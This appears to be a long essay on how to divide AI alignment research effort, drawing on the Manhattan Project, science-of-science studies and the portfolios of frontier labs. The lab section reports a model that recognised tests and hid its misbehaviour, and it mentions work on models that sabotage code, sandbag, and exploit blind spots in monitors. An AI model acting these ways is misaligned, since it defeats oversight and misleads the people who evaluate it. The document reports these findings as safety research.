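Building prototypes one at a time is the cheapest strategy but also the slowest. The Air Force should do this if each month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. If a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson supposed, the Air Force should build three prototypes at once.

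A fixed deadline has a stronger effect than a steady cost of delay. A fighter that arrives a month late is still useful, but an alignment method might not be. With a 40-month deadline, building two prototypes in turn is no better than building one, because the second can't lead to a finished aircraft in time. With a 60-month deadline, building two in turn gives the same 64% chance of success as building both at once, at a lower expected cost.

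The example favours parallel work partly because prototypes are cheap and informative. Nelson thought parallel work most clearly suited projects where the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. RAND's description of Nelson's paper adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. If the tests in the fighter example revealed nothing, a second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time.

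For alignment, the nearest equivalent of a prototype is a small experiment on a current model, so whether Nelson's argument applies depends on how much such experiments show about stronger systems. Someone who finds them informative can support many small projects now and expand the best ones later. But if you think they show almost nothing, you would have to support each agenda nearly to completion, which only a large field could do.

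Nelson's reasoning doesn't justify unlimited breadth. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND researchers found rapidly diminishing benefits after three or four parallel attempts. That number depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has only a 5% chance, and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. With six periods, the best plan is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects in successive periods, stopping after a success, which means running about 23 projects on average. With only one period, the planner would have to run 59 at once.

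### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is a famous example of parallel research under a deadline. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium was a newly discovered element that had to be made in a nuclear reactor.

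In May 1942, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, wanted recommendations on every approach to producing material for an atomic bomb, regardless of cost, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* reports that the review found no front runner and recommended pushing ahead with three ways of separating uranium and with the reactor route to plutonium. Scherer, who counts five routes, says each was expected to cost about $100 million. Bush's colleague James Conant warned that if they discarded some routes immediately, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

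The leaders' rankings of the methods were unreliable. According to Scherer, they changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the leaders considered the centrifuge one of the two best ways to separate uranium. But it ran into practical trouble, and General Leslie Groves dropped it soon after taking charge in September 1942.

Groves still kept several routes open. Lenfle quotes his view that if the project had to choose between a good method and a promising one, it should build both, because "Time was more important than money". At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer divided his staff much less evenly. Most of those working on bomb design worked on a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core, and an even smaller group studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish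 during the war.

By the spring of 1944, both main routes were in trouble. The uranium plants weren't enriching their material enough, so the project didn't have enough uranium for the bomb it had designed. Tests on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it would start reacting too early for the gun to work, which left the project without a design for a bomb that could use its plutonium.

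Oppenheimer took two weeks in July to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. He still asked for work on the plutonium gun to be shut down in a way that would let the laboratory resume it at any point in the next month, with no more than a month lost. For enriching uranium, he suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the beginning but Philip Abelson had kept working on independently for the Navy. Engineers then found that they could use the separation methods one after another, with each plant enriching the uranium a little further.

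Both routes produced a bomb in time, so the project benefited from having alternatives. It also changed its approach along the way instead of simply picking a winner from its original list. It moved people between methods, combined methods it had treated as competitors, and revived one that had survived only because someone outside the project was working on it. That revival further supports having several independent funders.

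*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) shows how much the parallel routes cost. Separating uranium took about 60% of the budget. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, and the first bombs of each type were ready within three days of each other. In hindsight, the United States could have skipped uranium, saved more than half the money and had a bomb at about the same time. But nobody could have known that in the summer of 1944, when implosion was still an unsolved problem.

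A programme can also pursue many routes but try too little variety within each. After the war, small teams made the centrifuge work through fairly minor changes with existing engineering techniques, and it became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the main obstacle during the war was that the American and Soviet teams committed too quickly to one basic design and then only adjusted it. An alignment agenda might similarly fail because a single team tested a single version of it, so a funder who gives every agenda one small team might reject good ideas.

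The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that alignment should copy its breadth. It is a single case, and people might cite it less often if it had run out of money in 1944 and failed. It also had almost unlimited government support. At its peak, it employed about a thousandth of the American population, so it could usually build a second plant without taking workers from the first. Skilled scientists were harder to replace, and Oppenheimer could save the implosion design only by moving people from the gun design. If he had divided Los Alamos's staff evenly between ten designs, quite possibly none would have been ready.

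The project's leaders also had two advantages that alignment researchers lack. A measurement could show conclusively that the plutonium gun would fail, and Groves and Oppenheimer could then move hundreds of people to another method. In alignment, researchers might not agree that an agenda had failed, and nobody could order the staff of several competing companies to work on something else.

### When nobody knows the deadline

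The war planners didn't know exactly how much time they had, and alignment researchers know even less. Current forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human researchers range from a few years to decades. Forethought considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. By October 2026, the first date was about fifteen months away, so a new agenda that takes two years to test would not be fully tested by then.

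Planning for a date in the middle of the plausible range is risky. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be three or twenty years away. An agenda that takes eleven years would finish too late in the first case and leave nine years unused in the second. A mix of projects, some taking three years and others twenty, would probably be more useful.

Uncertainty about the deadline also makes it riskier to start slowly. Scherer's planner ran only 21 of the 60 projects in the first three periods. If the deadline came at the end of the third period, those projects would give a 66% chance of success, compared with 79% from running ten in every period. The slower start saves money when the planner has all six periods, but not knowing the deadline is a reason to do more of the work early.

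Forethought suggests weighing each timeline by its probability and by leverage, or how much good a particular kind of work would do if that timeline were right. An invented example shows why both matter. Adding one researcher to a fast agenda would reduce the risk of disaster by two units if the deadline is short and by one if it's long. Adding one to a slow agenda would achieve nothing if the deadline is short but reduce the risk by three units if it's long. With a 30% chance of a short deadline, the expected reduction is 1.3 units for the fast agenda and 2.1 for the slow one. With a 60% chance, the reductions are 1.6 and 1.2.

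So someone who thinks a short deadline is fairly unlikely can reasonably join the slow agenda. That doesn't mean everyone should, because each extra person adds less than the one before.

People often argue that leverage is highest on short timelines, because the risk is greater and few others will have had time to work on it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that a later deadline gives the field time to grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies some of the field's people and money, has grown by about 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, so fewer valuable opportunities might be left.

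Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a faster transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. If they also thought 2027 was half as likely as 2035, they would need to reduce it by 2.6 to 3 points.

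These figures rest on guesses about politics and values that nobody can check, so they are much less reliable than the method. But the method explains why people with the same forecast should often do different work. Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if the deadline is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers who can start immediately have an advantage at the shorter end, and funders have one at the longer end because they need time to find and build projects that can use their money.

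An engineer who already works at an AI company may be able to improve its monitoring within months. A first-year student probably can't contribute much before 2028, so it makes sense for the student to prepare for a later deadline, even if both think an early one is more likely. Forethought similarly expects that on the 2027 timeline, outreach to students would be much less valuable and detailed plans that use existing techniques would be most valuable. If people specialise like this, the field can cover several possible deadlines.

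It's also easier to change direction if the deadline turns out to be late than if it turns out to be early. Researchers who spend two years on monitoring can move to slower work afterwards, and the skills and colleagues they gain may still be useful. If the deadline is early, researchers can't fit ten years of theory into the last six months. This favours putting a large share of people on urgent work first, but not postponing all the slow work, because some of it takes so long that it has to start early even if the deadline is late.

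People also have some control over the deadline. If companies or governments acted on the 2026 calls to slow AI development, researchers would have longer. A field that can barely finish one round of tests would benefit a lot. In the example with ten researchers and five agendas, a two-year delay would let them test a second agenda and raise their chance of success from 20% to 36%. Fifty researchers who had already tested all five would gain nothing from the same delay unless they had new agendas to try or needed the time to work out which of their results to trust.

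## What does the record of other sciences show?

Scientists in other fields have sometimes agreed on a wrong answer for decades. Zollman used the example of peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine), and advocates of diverse research communities still cite it.

### Peptic ulcers

For decades, ulcers had two rival explanations, excess stomach acid and bacterial infection. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how the bacterial explanation nearly disappeared. Early studies seemed to favour acid. Then in 1954, an influential study by Palmer found no bacteria in stomach tissue, which seemed to rule out infection. Most researchers accepted this and stopped working on bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the idea, and in 1984 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, published what Singer and Garzino Demo regard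 as decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible.

A published error does little harm unless a field accepts it as fact, but then it can misdirect grants and treatment for years. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* gives another mistaken belief about ulcers, that stress causes them, as a clear example.

It's hard to estimate how much harm the delay did. Marshall and Warren's study came thirty years after Palmer's, but premature agreement may account for only part of that time. A more open-minded community might still have needed ten or twenty years to find the infection. Estimating the harm would require guessing when that community would have succeeded and how many patients an earlier treatment would have cured.

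The case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people chose it knowing how it ended. Medicine has presumably had many minority theories that deserved their neglect, and hardly anyone writes about the researchers who kept working on them. Suppose doctors had abandoned 100 explanations of various diseases, and three were correct. Keeping two researchers on each for thirty years would take 6,000 researcher-years, or 2,000 for every correct explanation. That would be well worthwhile for a discovery as important as the cause of ulcers, but perhaps not for a minor one. Without a count of the failures, nobody can tell whether medicine should have supported more minority theories.

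In this case there were two main explanations, and a few dissenters were enough to save the neglected one. That gives a field some reason to keep a small group on an unpopular agenda, but little reason to divide its effort evenly or to invent dozens of new agendas.

### How often scientists take risks

One way to avoid relying on hand-picked cases is to study a whole literature, including the unremarkable parts. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) did this for biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. Using about 6.5 million abstracts from the MEDLINE database, they linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. An article could repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the literature.

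Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were missing opportunities. Most possible links are probably worthless, but it would be quite a coincidence if the worthwhile ones had become rarer at just the rate needed to keep scientists' choices the same.

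Riskier work earned more citations. Articles with only known links averaged 8.38, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But these averages leave out projects that never led to a publication, and risky projects presumably fail more often. If a safe project has an 80% chance of publication, a project that tries a new link would need a 61% chance to earn as many citations on average, and one that tries a new chemical would need 52%. Foster and colleagues thought the real chances were probably lower, so a scientist who cared only about citations should choose safe projects.

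Some scientists may take risks because they hope for an extraordinary success. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used riskier strategies more than typical scientists did. However, prizes go to people whose risks succeeded, so this comparison can't show how often the same risks fail.

If alignment researchers face similar incentives, they will probably propose fewer unusual projects than a funder who wants breadth would like. The study doesn't show how many fewer, because it has no data on failed projects and no measure of how much risk would be best for science. Some of its links are also between chemicals that an article mentions together only incidentally.

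Researchers may also find it hard to move into a new area alone. Tripodi, Chiaromonte and Lillo (2020), in *Knowledge and Social Relatedness Shape Research Portfolio Diversification*, analysed 105,558 physicists and found that most worked in no more than five subfields. Physicists were more likely to work outside their specialism if they had a co-author who specialised in the other subfield, and the link was strongest when the two subfields had little in common. The co-author isn't necessarily the cause, since a physicist who has already decided to move may look for one. Still, a funder who wants an interpretability researcher to try agent foundations might do better to pay for a joint project than to fund the researcher to make the move alone.

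### Funding that tolerates early failure

In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, on targeting particular genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into that project, within four years had strong evidence that gene targeting worked, and later shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it.

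Like the ulcer story, this is a memorable success that leaves out the scientists who ignored similar advice and failed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the source of the story, also tests whether funders can encourage such risk-taking. It compares NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit.

A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure. HHMI usually appoints a scientist for five years, allows changes of direction and gives detailed feedback. Its first review is lenient. It ended about 16% of appointments, while the second review ended 28% of those that remained, and only the second depended much on what the scientist had achieved. A scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while it winds down.

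The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues dropped scientists from either group who had no good match in the other, and gave more weight to prize-winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment. By their preferred estimates, the programme increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%.

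HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and their topics changed more. If HHMI had just picked better scientists, they would have had more hits but not more flops, so the increase in both suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because HHMI did not choose people at random. Its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar. Because the programme combined long appointments, freedom and good feedback, nobody can tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

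HHMI gave generous support to a few people whom an elite panel had chosen, then let them decide what to work on. Its example is therefore also not straightforwardly a case for dispersing money. An alignment funder could do the same, concentrating money on a few people while staying open about agendas, but it would have to be confident that it could pick the people.

### Large grants and small ones

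*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large amounts to a few researchers or smaller amounts to many. Nineteen of the papers measured how research performance varied with grant size. In 17 of them, larger grants made no difference, were associated with worse performance, or brought little extra benefit above a certain size. The other two found that performance rose with funding, but did not check whether the gains shrank as grants got larger.

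The grant size at which returns diminish varies widely. In Berg's analysis of 2,938 grants from one NIH institute, funding above about $250,000–300,000 brought only modest gains, and output fell above about $750,000. Doyle and colleagues studied 1,755 mental health research grants and found that returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. Grants can also be too small to be efficient, so these studies don't support splitting money as finely as possible.

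Diminishing returns within one group also don't prove that the next group would use the money better, since the applicant who just missed out may have a weaker project. Most of the studies measured performance by counting publications or citations. Nearly half of the papers in the review covered medical science.

For alignment, the larger problem is that Aagaard and colleagues studied how funding is spread across people and groups, not across ideas. Ten laboratories with equal grants could all work on the same idea, and one large laboratory could pursue several. Madsen and Aagaard (2020) found in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* that money can also concentrate on topics. They think one reason is that Danish funders have overlapping priorities and don't coordinate. Having several alignment funders may therefore add little variety if they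 all favor the same proposals.

### Independent teams on the same question

A field can also spread its effort by having several teams study the same question separately. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested whether this makes findings more reliable. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the expression of a gene, and checked them against a large set of experiments run by robots. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

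Danchev and colleagues measured how centralised the research was, meaning how far a few authors dominated it, for 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were about a third of those for the least centralised (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.27–0.48). Even with many supporting papers, a claim studied only by a centralised community was no more likely to replicate than a claim from a single paper.

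In one study, papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they didn't. Some of the agreement between papers with shared authors may therefore come from shared methods or expectations. But the study was observational, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A true claim may attract independent teams because outsiders can easily confirm it. Scientists who have worked together before also tend to be more productive, so insisting on new teams would probably reduce output.

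This is evidence for putting several independent teams on one agenda, which leaves money for fewer agendas. With money for ten teams, a field could test ten agendas once or five agendas twice. Navaie's small sample of alignment papers contained no outside checks, so testing fewer agendas twice probably deserves more attention than it gets.

### What happens when a field grows

Alignment is still a small field, but it could grow quickly if governments or companies spent much more on it. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. In fields that published more papers each year, the list of most-cited papers changed less. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with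 100,000.

New papers in large fields were also less likely to be disruptive. A disruptive paper is, roughly, one that later papers cite without citing the work it built on. The table shows Chu and Evans's estimates.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share that disrupted earlier work more than they developed it | Share that ranked among the most disruptive 5% of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
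| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

They offer two explanations. Overloaded readers may understand new work only through its relation to papers they already know, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers. Alternatively, so many new ideas may arrive at once that none gets enough attention to spread. The second explanation suggests a drawback to pursuing many agendas. If funders launched thirty new alignment agendas in one year, each might have too few readers to criticise it properly or build on it.

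Chu and Evans discuss a more favourable interpretation in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. A small field may try several directions until it finds a fruitful set of shared ideas, which then allow it to grow. Agreement would then be a cause of growth and a sign of health. They found that a field's size mattered even after accounting for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out.

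A stable list of famous papers doesn't necessarily mean a stagnant field, either. The most-cited article in molecular biology has held first place since 1982, yet Chu and Evans agree that the field is hardly stagnant. The article describes a way to measure protein, and people can keep citing a useful tool while their ideas change completely.

### What concentration does well

Large laboratories can buy equipment that small ones can't afford, and funders spend less time reviewing a few big applications than many small ones. Stable funding may also give a group the confidence to try something risky. Aagaard and colleagues found far more authors arguing for dispersing funding than for concentrating it, but the argument about equipment is hard to dismiss for an alignment agenda that requires training large models.

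Exploratory scientists also seem to need specialists. Pelletier and Wirtz (2023), in *Sails and Anchors*, estimated the breadth of biomedical scientists' interests from their past papers. Adding members with wide-ranging interests helped a team combine distant ideas, but only up to a point. The most disruptive teams had a substantial share of both explorers and specialists, while teams of mostly specialists tended to consolidate existing knowledge. Pelletier and Wirtz think specialists are needed to challenge new ideas and fit them into existing science. Their results are about teams, so they don't show how many specialists a whole field needs, but they suggest that an alignment funder should be wary of backing only people who want to start something new.

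Machine learning may be the best recent example of successful concentration. Its researchers share benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring and ranking models. One covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They also have scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as its size, training data and computing power increase. A company can therefore find out fairly quickly whether a change has helped, and it has a method for deciding what to do next.

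Singer and Garzino Demo accept that this approach has worked, but they argue that it has narrowed the field. A high score attracts investment, staff and customers, and the popular benchmarks score one model at a time, so someone who wants to build a diverse team of models has much less to gain. They don't measure how much work the benchmarks displaced, and they have a rival approach to promote, but the incentive they describe is real enough. A widely accepted alignment benchmark would speed up work on whatever it measured, but it might also draw people away from dangers it missed.

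### What carries over to alignment

Doctors who disagreed about the cause of ulcers could still agree on whether a patient had recovered. Chemists can check whether two substances react, and machine learning researchers accept the same test scores. Alignment researchers have no such shared test for much more capable systems, so a small group with the right agenda might be unable to prove that it was right, however long funders supported them.

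None of these fields had a fixed deadline either. The discovery about ulcers was worth having even though it came late. HHMI scientists began to pull ahead of the others only four or five years after their appointment, so a funder who copied the programme in October 2026 shouldn't expect better results before about 2030. Those results would come too late if AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe arrive in 2028, but the programme might be a very good investment if they arrive in 2040. The Manhattan Project did have a deadline, but its engineers could measure whether a design would work.

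Citations would be a particularly poor measure of success in alignment. Far more people work on iterative alignment than on the learning-theoretic agenda, so many more people might cite a paper on iterative alignment, whatever its value. Replication is a better measure, although Devezer and colleagues found that a community can reproduce its results without reaching the truth.

The findings about how researchers behave probably carry over best to alignment. Alignment researchers also have careers to protect, so they are likely to avoid risky projects if a funder reviews them every year and punishes failure. Independent teams are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whatever they study. But none of these studies measured whether a field that backed more approaches solved its main problem sooner, which is what a funder choosing between five agendas and fifty would most want to know.

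## How have frontier laboratories balanced breadth against depth?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many of the people who work on alignment and control the models that much of the research needs. They also influence what outsiders study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. If all three neglect an agenda, it will probably get less attention elsewhere too.

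### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a "portfolio approach" to research. The company didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it wanted work that would help in three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient. The main risks are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power, and Anthropic might move people to those problems.
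- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers and develop safer ways to train AI. Improving existing techniques might be enough at the easier end, while interpretability looked like the best hope at the harder end.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would collect evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent anyone from building one.

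The same project can help in more than one scenario. Anthropic divided its alignment work into developing training methods and testing whether they really worked. If alignment is fairly easy, the methods make systems safe and the tests confirm it. If alignment is impossible, the methods fail, but tests that detect the failure provide evidence for stopping.

Krakovna wanted the field to prepare for different designs of AI, whereas Anthropic mainly spread its work over different levels of difficulty that alignment might have. Its research directions in 2023 included interpretability, scalable oversight, and rewarding models for good reasoning steps instead of good results. Nearly all of this work was about large language models, so most of it would lose value at once if some other kind of system turned out to be the dangerous one. Anthropic thought theory had a place, but expected experiments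 on the most advanced models to be more relevant, partly because some dangers may not appear in smaller ones.

Anthropic's focus on frontier models may be reasonable for one company. Few organisations could experiment on these models in 2023, and Anthropic would have wasted this advantage by copying MIRI. But somebody else would have to prepare for AI systems with other designs.

### The bet on interpretability

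Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". It hoped to reverse engineer neural networks thoroughly enough to check a model for dangerous goals, much as a programmer reviews code. Success in the other research directions would make interpretability more important, because models would then behave well even in very hard tests, whether they were safe or had learned to deceive their testers. Anthropic thought interpretability might be able to tell safe models from deceptive ones and that other methods probably couldn't.

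*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a version of this problem that appeared in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell unexpectedly to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

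The fix was only partial, so the true rate could be higher. Changing a model's internal activity can also have side effects, which might account for some of the bad behaviour. Still, Anthropic had good reason to doubt the original rate of zero.

The bet on interpretability had therefore succeeded, though not in the way Anthropic described in 2023. Lindsey's team found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, not by reverse engineering the model, and more elaborate interpretability tools did no better.

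Anthropic's recent publications suggest that it now puts a lot of effort into catching misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has these projects from May to July 2026:

- case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud
- a benchmark of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors
- a framework for testing training methods against an AI that deliberately underperforms at tasks such as alignment research
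- a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off.

All four concern language models. Anthropic is also testing whether AI agents can do some alignment training themselves, as it reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

Interpretability remains a substantial programme. Anthropic lists 51 posts from its alignment team, 38 from the team that stress-tests models' capabilities, 35 from interpretability and 25 from the team that studies AI's effects on society. However, post counts may not reflect how the company divides its staff or computing power.

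In a job advertisement, Anthropic says it works as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" because it expects the most valuable AI research to be big science. A few big efforts might still cover all three scenarios in the portfolio, since the same tests are useful in each. But a company organised this way has little room for an agenda that needs three people working for ten years.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

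Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), covers four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on technical work against the first two.

The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, by making training more robust and helping people supervise systems that are hard to judge. The second is to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway, by monitoring it and restricting its access. Interpretability supports both.

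A second line of defence adds less if it tends to fail when the first does. Suppose training produces a misaligned model 20% of the time, and monitoring misses 20% of serious misbehaviour. If these failures are independent, both happen 4% of the time. But a model might be misaligned because it learned to fool its supervisors in training, and it might then fool the monitors too. If monitoring misses 60% of its misbehaviour, both lines fail 12% of the time.

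### Cutting back on sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, by combining only a few features at a time from a much larger set. If every feature matched a recognisable concept, many other interpretability problems would become easier.

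The team judged its autoencoders partly by how accurately they rebuilt the activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be for the features to be useful. In hindsight, the team thought its first six months had revealed little about whether the approach would succeed.

Practical tests were more informative. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those the detectors had been trained on. Contrary to the team's expectations, a detector built from a few understandable features did worse on these unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which just takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers.

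Other results pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders initially looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. Two members of DeepMind's team, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote the paper, so it was not fully independent confirmation. Some independent confirmation came after DeepMind had changed course. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

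By late 2025, the DeepMind team had deprioritized autoencoders and stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda (2025) explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead".

The team now tries to give each project a "proxy task", which stands in for a problem researchers expect with future models and which they can measure on a current one. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it. Researchers start with the simplest method that might work. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to check after about two weeks whether they are making progress.

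This is a good example of a laboratory reducing a large bet because of evidence. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and it later released a new set for Google's Gemma 3 models. It also calls reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't say everyone should stop.

The evidence was not decisive, however. There may have been little reason to expect understandable features to help detect harmful intent, in which case the failure is weaker evidence against autoencoders in general. A new tool may also need years of development before it beats a simple method. And a proxy task can mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceived people strategically.

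A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will help, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter also thought that much of the alignment field now aims only to reduce risk a little and has given up on a breakthrough that might solve the problem. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially.

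The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They still think too many already do, because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. Someone could agree with this advice now but reject it in a few years if most of the field had followed it.

Too many people may also have made the same bet. One long-standing critic of interpretability commented that it had dominated for years because the community deferred too much to an admired researcher. If that's right, fewer people could have got the same disappointing results, and the rest could have worked on something else.

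The laboratories provide some variety without planning it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic lets researchers explore a surprising behaviour freely and uses practical tasks mainly to check their conclusions at the end. DeepMind's team thinks this has worked unusually well for Lindsey's group but wouldn't recommend it to most people. The field can learn from both approaches if the teams publish their results.

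### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to do this by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one.

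This was a concentrated strategy, although the team tried several methods within it, such as using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that Leike planned to continue research on AI-assisted safety at Anthropic.

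DeepMind cut back on autoencoders because of disappointing experiments, but OpenAI published no comparable result showing that Superalignment's goal was unachievable. The loss of the Superalignment team is therefore poor evidence about whether its agenda was good, though it does show that an agenda can lose its team for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Leike was able to take his ideas to another company, much as the Navy kept working on thermal diffusion after the Manhattan Project had rejected it.

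### OpenAI's grant to outside researchers

In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's reasons, given in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, closely resemble the case for agenda pluralism. Today's dominant methods may not scale as expected, and a fundamental breakthrough in AI could change the alignment problem itself. The field would then need conceptual work that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. OpenAI adds that laboratories have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research.

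OpenAI wants to do the work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power itself, while outsiders explore ideas that don't fit its plans. This division of labour is sensible because a complexity theorist, for example, can work as well at a university as at a laboratory, and probably at lower cost. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects, so the money may reach researchers OpenAI's staff would not have chosen.

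The grant is small, though OpenAI gave no figure for its internal alignment budget to compare it with. At a rough guess, a researcher costs a laboratory $500,000 a year, including computing power. At that rate, the grant would pay for 15 researcher-years, and a laboratory with 100 alignment researchers would spend the same amount in less than two months. The computing power OpenAI promised to the Superalignment team was almost certainly worth many times as much as the grant.

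A small grant can still do a lot of good if it pays for the first few people working on neglected methods. The fund typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, so OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million could support between five and 112 projects. But one grant is a modest response if OpenAI thinks there is a serious chance that today's methods won't scale. The research would help only if someone at a laboratory later turned it into something the company could use.

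OpenAI's other support for outsiders is closer to its own research. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include evaluations, robustness and overseeing AI agents, and OpenAI especially wants work grounded in experiments. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and receive credits for using its models, but they can't access its internal systems. The fellowship may do more to bring in new people than to add new agendas.

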